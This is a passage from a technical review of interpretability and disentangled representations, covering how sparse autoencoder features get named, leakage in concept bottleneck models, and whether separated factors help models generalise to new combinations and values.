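All these designs date from 2018 or earlier, and the models had at most ten dimensions. Ross and colleagues suspected that people could not understand a code with 100 dimensions unless only a few mattered at a time. Sparse autoencoders meet that condition, but they have thousands of features, too many for anyone to try every slider, so users depend on the features' names.

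### Names that suit the pictures

Software now writes most of these names. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions comparable codes. They rotate CLIP's 768-number code until a few large numbers are enough to rebuild it approximately. Each new axis then gets the word whose code is closest to it in direction.

The researchers ran three user studies with similar models. In the first, 23 people compared two lists of five words for each of eight images and tended to prefer the words from the rotated code to those from a sparse autoencoder. In the second, 22 people saw six words per image, three from each method, and ticked the relevant ones. They often ticked two or three words from the rotated code, but usually one or none from the sparse autoencoder. In the third, 21 people rated a text generator's descriptions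 of ten images. Descriptions based on a few numbers of the rotated code did almost as well as those based on the full code, but descriptions based on a few numbers of the original code rarely fitted the image.

Names can also fit better when the software considers where in the image a feature is active. A feature that responds to number plates might otherwise be named "car", because cars surround the plates. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) compared names based on the relevant image regions with names based on whole images. They chose 15 features that the two methods had named differently and showed 32 people the five images that most activated each feature, with the active regions highlighted. Participants preferred the names based on regions.

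These studies show that people find the words appropriate, which is weaker than showing that they understand the features. The participants never had to predict how a feature would respond to a new image. One dimension that Kubaty and colleagues present is named "lure", but it responds to caught fish and to anglers with their equipment. Someone who saw only the name would probably expect something narrower.

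People's broader judgements have passed a stricter check. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) had raters label dimensions of vision models as semantic, visual or both, then compared how well each dimension could be predicted from measures of meaning and from simple image statistics, such as brightness and contrast. For a purely semantic and a purely visual dimension picked at random, this comparison agreed with the raters about 90% of the time. However, people can recognise that a dimension concerns meaning without knowing what it means.

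### Names that fail to predict

A name should help someone predict when a feature will be active. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a test of this in which a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, reads or views an explanation of a feature and picks which of two images activates it more. The test covers 1,000 features, with five pairs of images each. It excludes features that are active very often or almost never, and those that respond mainly to backgrounds, so it provides little evidence about the features that are hardest to explain.

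Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether the automatic names given to a model's features still fit when the same meaning appears in another form. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. In 300 sentences, Karne looked for features of the language model Gemma-3-27B that were active for both the English original and a reworded Russian version. Karne kept the features whose names described a topic or meaning, then counted how often they were inactive for other versions of the same sentence.

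| Version of the sentence | Inactive, layer 16 | Inactive, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

For example, a feature named "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. A reader couldn't tell this from the name. Karne selected features that were active in English and Russian, which lowers the figures for those languages but doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. Karne checked only the end of each sentence, and a related feature may have been active instead, so the model may not have lost the meaning in every case.

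Even people who research interpretability can struggle to understand the features a model finds. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five doctoral students in the field half an hour to explore the 6,144 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a news classifier. Some found features with no clear meaning, or features whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce. A phrase that had activated a feature in an article didn't always activate it again when copied into the test box, because the feature's activation also depended on the rest of the article.

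A name that predicts when a feature is active may still be a poor guide to the feature's effects. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that automatic names come entirely from the texts that activate a feature. They propose a stricter standard, under which the feature must be active when the concept appears and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output. Using public autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1, they reproduced the basic demonstrations of steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

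### Building in human concepts

Researchers can instead choose the concepts first and train the model to use them. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input, then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. To identify a bird, it might first estimate whether the bird has a hooked beak and red wings. A person can read these estimates and correct any that are wrong. The digit experiment supports this approach, since people did best with the model trained on labels.

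The strongest objection is *leakage*, which means that the number for a concept also carries other information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) studies a task with two yes-or-no concepts in which the answer is yes if at least one of them is present. Suppose a model gives the first concept these scores:

| First concept | Second concept | Score for the first | Correct answer |
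|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.1 | no |
| absent | present | 0.2 | yes |
| present | either | 0.9 | yes |

The score, when rounded to 0 or 1, always correctly indicates whether the first concept is present. But the unrounded score also reveals the answer, which is yes whenever the score is above 0.15. If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing whether the first is present provides about 0.31 bits about the answer, while the score provides all 0.81 bits. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this excess *task leakage*. The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 also reveals whether the second concept is present. This is *inter-concept leakage*.

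*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns that, because of leakage, a score of 0.2 can't be read as a 20% chance that the first concept is present, though a user would probably read it that way. Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose only the second concept is present, and an expert who sees that the first is absent changes its score from 0.2 to 0. If the model bases its answer on this score, the correction changes the answer from yes, which was right, to no.

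Rounding every concept to yes or no before the final prediction would close this particular leak, but it would reduce accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Some designs replace each concept's single number with a longer code to recover accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these richer codes tend to leak more. Labels therefore work best when experts can list everything relevant, which leaves little for the model to discover.

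### Choosing codes that people find simple

Another response is to look for codes that people would find simple, without labelling any concepts. In *Where and What?* (2021), Zhu, Xu and Tao proposed two general rules. Each dimension should change a consistent area of the image, as one controlling a fringe changes the top of a face, and the change should be easy to see.

To apply the second rule, they generate two images whose codes differ in one dimension, and a second network estimates both codes from the images. Its estimate of the changed dimension has to be correct for each image, but for the other dimensions only the average of its two estimates has to be correct. The generator therefore does best when each dimension makes a change that is easy to recognise.

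They also rank finished models by how much the image appears to change as each dimension runs through its range. They measure this change with an image network, VGG16, and rank models with less change higher. In one test, the total change was lowest when one dimension controlled the wall colour and another the floor colour. It rose when the researchers rotated the code so that each dimension changed both colours, although the rotated dimensions were still independent.

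A model that ignores some factors also looks simple, so simplicity can be misleading. Across 1,800 models trained on dSprites, the ranking's correlation with DCI disentanglement was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.72 when Zhu and colleagues excluded models that used fewer than five dimensions. The rule about areas also failed on dSprites, where a shape can move anywhere in the image.

A more basic objection is that several codes can be equally simple. Zhu and colleagues accept that a model can't determine whether someone wants colours as red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. The same is true of current and voltage in the circuit. They also tested their method with scores and example images, which doesn't show whether people would understand its codes better.

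Simplicity may not be enough for understanding. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that people predicted an algorithm's behaviour correctly 85% of the time when it met all three conditions of availability, compactness and alignment, and 54% of the time on average when it did not. For most algorithms that failed even one condition, people's predictions were little better than the baseline, so a compact algorithm could still be hard to predict.

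### Using factors without names

The remaining option is to use whatever factors work, whether or not people understand them. Ronge and colleagues lean this way for language models, suggesting that research should focus less on making internal representations interpretable and more on reliably predicting and controlling the output. This is sensible for some purposes, such as detecting altered cells in microscope images. A classifier can use an unnamed dimension as easily as a named one, and its users can check the results against cells whose condition they know.

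The strongest objection is that tests cover only the cases someone thought of trying. A name, even an imperfect one, lets people predict how a feature will behave in other cases. Karne could tell that something was wrong with the "Olympic athletes" feature because its name implied that it should respond to the skier in any alphabet. If Karne had known the feature only by its number, its failure to respond to the Cyrillic sentence would not have looked like a fault.

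## Whether separated factors help with new tasks and new combinations

Separating factors might be worthwhile even if people never understand the result. Researchers have hoped that a system given separated factors would learn new tasks from fewer examples, ignore nuisance factors more easily, and handle combinations absent from its training, such as a familiar mug seen from an unfamiliar angle. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) is an early source of the third hope, and argues that a model that captures the factors should be able to recombine values it has already learned.

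Suppose the task is to tell whether a shape is past column 10. With the column-and-row code, a predictor can use the column number alone, so the row doesn't affect its prediction. With the sum-and-difference code, it has to work out the column from both numbers. A linear predictor learns this easily, but a decision tree, which compares one number at a time with a threshold, needs many comparisons to approximate the same rule. The advantage of separation therefore depends on the predictor, and it should shrink as examples accumulate. Either code would also let a rule learned from hearts work for squares, if the encoder computes the code correctly for them.

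### Learning from fewer examples

The study of 12,000 models found no reliable gain in efficiency when the task was to predict single factors. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues tried a harder task, modelled on a common type of IQ test, in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Within each row, one to three factors stayed the same. For example, if the first row showed only hearts, the second showed only squares, and the third began with two ellipses, the missing picture had to show an ellipse. The system chose from six candidates.

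Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 VAEs of several kinds on images from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. They then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each VAE, 3,600 in all, and compared the networks' accuracy with the VAEs' disentanglement scores. Up to about 20,000 training steps, networks were markedly more accurate when their codes had higher β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy much less well. By 100,000 steps, the correlation with disentanglement had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor. Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D test with codes learned from pairs of images and also found a benefit only at low sample sizes.

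"Few" examples is relative here, since 20,000 steps with 32 new puzzles each amount to 640,000 puzzles. The two scores that best predicted accuracy are also the ones that reach their maximum for the mixed code (2a + b, a + 2b), so the useful property may be less strict than full separation.

Comparing different VAEs also leaves open whether the better codes simply held more information. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) avoids this problem by rotating a separated code, which mixes the factors without losing information. The task was to pick the image that matched a description. Accuracy fell as the rotation approached 45 degrees and recovered towards 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps dimensions and flips signs. But the method assumes that its input is separated, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a more flexible learner would lose.

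### Squares that never appear on the right

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested models on new combinations by removing images from the training set. In one test they removed every dSprites image with a square in the right half, which was 122,880 images, or a sixth of the dataset. The training set still had squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on both sides, so it included every shape and every horizontal position.

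To redraw a square in column 24, a model needs an encoder that outputs the code for "square" and "column 24", and a decoder that draws the right picture from that code. Training tests neither step, because the training images contain no squares on the right. The encoder can get such squares wrong, and the decoder can draw anything from their code, without increasing the training error.

Plain VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with a wide range of disentanglement scores all failed to draw squares on the right. The entangled models tended to put a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. When Montero and colleagues withheld only one narrow combination out of 243, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner, every model succeeded, however entangled. The training set still contained many nearly identical pictures,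 so the models could succeed by similarity alone.

In another experiment, the model received two pictures and had to change one factor of the first, such as shape, to match the second. This task encouraged separation, but the results followed the same pattern. The table shows the model's error in predicting pixels, so lower is better.

| Withheld from training | Disentanglement score | Error, training | Error, withheld |
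|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| A whole range of values of one factor | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

### Failures of the encoder and of the decoder

These failures could come from either the encoder or the decoder. To test the decoder alone, Montero and colleagues gave it the true factors, a perfectly separated code, in place of the encoder's output. It still failed to draw the withheld combinations.

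Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined the same failure in an even simpler setting. A network received the exact column and row of a spot and had to draw it. The training set left out spots in a central square, although every column and row occurred elsewhere. Given a position in that square, the networks drew several spots at once, in effect overlaying training images with the right column on others with the right row. The column and row were separate in the input but became increasingly mixed in the networks' later layers. Liang and colleagues fixed the problem by forcing the networks to turn each factor into an image-like form first. For instance, a column could become a vertical stripe and a row a horizontal one, with the spot where they cross.

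Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, then tested the encoder. Their models typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95 on the training images. When given a square on the right, these models usually encoded its position correctly, but the code for its shape shifted towards shapes they had seen there. Encoders trained with labels to report the true factors made similar errors. So did new encoders trained to work with a fixed decoder, and there only the encoder could be at fault because the decoder had learned from the full collection.

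*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on learned codes often did no better than chance at identifying an object's shape and size in new combinations.

Some combinations are easy, however. The 2022 models could handle a floor colour and a wall colour they had never seen together in Shapes3D. These two factors control different pixels, so a model can learn each separately. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, and Montero and colleagues call such factors *interactive*. This distinction helps explain some earlier successes. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) tested a decoder designed to make positions easy to represent, and reports almost perfect results even when the training images left out a region of positions. Montero and colleagues reproduced this success with circles, but it disappeared when the training images contained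 both triangles and squares and only the squares were missing from the middle.

### Values outside the training range

A new value is harder than a new combination, because the learner has to extend a pattern beyond the values it has seen. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They compared 17 approaches on four image collections, training more than 2,000 models to predict the factors in each picture. The approaches included VAEs, methods that learn from pairs, ordinary supervised networks, and networks pretrained on large photograph collections. They used about 30% of each collection for training.

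No approach succeeded on every test, and performance fell most on the robot-arm photographs. When the true value lay outside the training range, the models generally predicted a value closer to the training average. For example, a model trained on shapes in columns 0 to 15, with an average of 7.5, might predict 14.5 for a shape in column 25. That prediction is 7 columns from the average, while the true position is 17.5 columns from it, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Most of the measured ratios were between 0 and 1.

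When only one factor was out of range, the models usually still predicted the others accurately. Codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to give better predictions, with a correlation of 0.63. But the methods designed for disentanglement did worse overall than ordinary supervised networks.

### Combinations that a model can provably handle

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that success is possible for one class of decoder. An *additive* decoder draws a separate image from each part of the code and adds the images together, pixel by pixel:

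f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Their example is a picture of two balls, each of which can be high or low, where training never shows both high. For an additive generator, the missing picture follows from three familiar ones:

both high = (first high, second low) + (first low, second high) − both low

The low balls cancel and the two high ones remain. The same sum doesn't produce a square on the right. If we add a square on the left to a heart on the right and subtract a heart on the left, we get a heart on the right and scraps of a square on the left. Shape and position don't contribute separately to the image, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

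Several other conditions restrict the result:

- The true generator must be additive as well as the learned one, which rules out one object hiding part of another.
- The true generator must be smooth, reversible and sufficiently curved.
- The training examples must form one connected region, with no gap that separates some from the rest.
- The model must reconstruct the training images perfectly, and its designer must know how many numbers each part needs.

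However, the factors can be strongly dependent. The theorem also guarantees that the learned code separates the parts, though the factors within a part may stay mixed. For example, a part that describes one ball may mix that ball's column and row. The theorem therefore covers new combinations of objects, but not new combinations of one object's properties.

In the two-ball experiment, the researchers scored out of 100 how well each number in the code followed the height of one ball. On the withheld pictures, additive decoders averaged 89.5 and ordinary ones 73.7. Only the additive decoders could draw both balls high.

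Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, use a wider class that adds a limited number of polynomial terms so that parts can interact. They describe it as the largest class known to make new combinations predictable. It still excludes shape and position in dSprites. A square and a heart look the same at a given pixel when both are far from it, and differ only when they are near it. A polynomial that is constant over a range of positions is constant everywhere, so no such term can produce this difference.

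Brady and colleagues also found that these conditions are much easier to impose on a decoder than on an encoder. In an additive decoder, moving one ball changes the picture in the same way wherever the other ball is. A designer can enforce this for every code, including codes for combinations missing from the training set. The corresponding rule for an encoder depends on where the possible images lie in the space of all pixel arrangements, and nobody knows this for images outside the training set.

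They therefore recommend using the decoder to correct the encoder in one of two ways. In *replay*, the model recombines parts of familiar codes, draws the resulting pictures and trains its encoder on them. In *search*, the encoder produces an initial code for a new picture, and the model then adjusts that code until the decoder reproduces the picture. Both methods depend on a decoder that draws new combinations correctly.

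### Recent models and unfamiliar viewpoints

Brady and colleagues tested encoders on realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. An answer counted as correct only if the model identified everything the test asked about, so a model that scored near zero may still have recognised some of it. The table gives the range over three encoders trained from scratch.

| Withheld combinations | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new |
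|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 99.8–100% | 0–8% |
| Animal and texture | 99.9–100% | 53–65% |
| Two animals | 99.9–100% | 96–100% |

The animals never overlapped, so pairs of animals were the easy case. Replay considerably improved results for new backgrounds, and search improved them further. Search also helped with new textures, where replay was impossible because the code didn't store animal and texture in separate parts.

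Encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were pretrained on very large image collections, did much better than those trained from scratch, even without replay or search. The older failures therefore don't apply directly to current models. But those collections may already include many of the unusual combinations, so the improvement may not come from a better ability to combine factors.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a successful model's code must look like. Suppose a code represents a heart on the left as (0, 0), a heart on the right as (1, 0) and a square on the left as (0, 1). A linear classifier trained on these three can identify the shape by checking whether the second number is above 0.5. It will recognise a square on the right if the encoder puts it at (1, 1), but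 not at (1, 0.2).

One proof shows that, under certain conditions, a model can generalise to new combinations of concepts only if its code is a sum of one contribution per concept and changes in different concepts point in perpendicular directions. The proof covers linear classifiers and concepts with two values each. It also assumes that every permitted training set leads to exactly the same predicted probabilities, which is an idealisation. With ten concepts there are 1,024 combinations, and the permitted training sets contain either any 513 of them or a carefully chosen 11. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models partly had this structure, and those with more of it recognised new combinations more accurately.

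This requirement is weaker than disentanglement, and the sum-and-difference code meets it. Moving to the next column changes the code by (1, 1), and moving to the next row changes it by (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, even though each number in the code depends on both factors.

The evidence on new viewpoints is thinner. Brady and colleagues withheld backgrounds, textures and pairs of animals, but not viewpoints. In one of their 2021 tests, Montero and colleagues withheld squares turned by more than 90 degrees, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so nearly identical pictures stayed in the training set. Jaiswal and colleagues ran a more informative test. They trained codes to discard rotation, and these worked much less well for digits at an unseen angle than for digits at familiar ones.

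Viewpoint is also likely to be difficult. Object and viewpoint jointly determine the same pixels, so an additive decoder can't combine them. If nobody has photographed the back of a particular mug, a system may also need information about mugs in general to recognise it from behind. Separating the factors in the available pictures doesn't supply that information.

### Whether the failures count against separation

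One defence of disentanglement is that these models never achieved it. Most unsupervised VAEs separate factors only partly, and *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) suggests that models lose whatever separation they had when the data shift. Schott and colleagues also gave a predictor a code that was correctly separated on the test images, and it predicted the new combinations and values almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99.

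This defence works for encoders only if "disentangled" means separated for every possible image. A disentangled encoder then encodes a square on the right correctly by definition, but nobody can know that an encoder is disentangled without testing it on new combinations. The usual scores measure separation only on the training images, and by that standard the 2022 models of Montero and colleagues were close to disentangled but still failed on new combinations.

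The defence doesn't work for decoders. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, and in the 2021 test with true factors, the decoder received perfect codes and still produced the wrong images. Separating the factors is therefore not enough to produce new combinations, as Lachapelle and colleagues also conclude from their theory. The model must also combine the factors correctly, and a separated code doesn't determine how to combine factors that interact. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on interacting factors, and still describes the relationship between disentanglement and new combinations as unclear.
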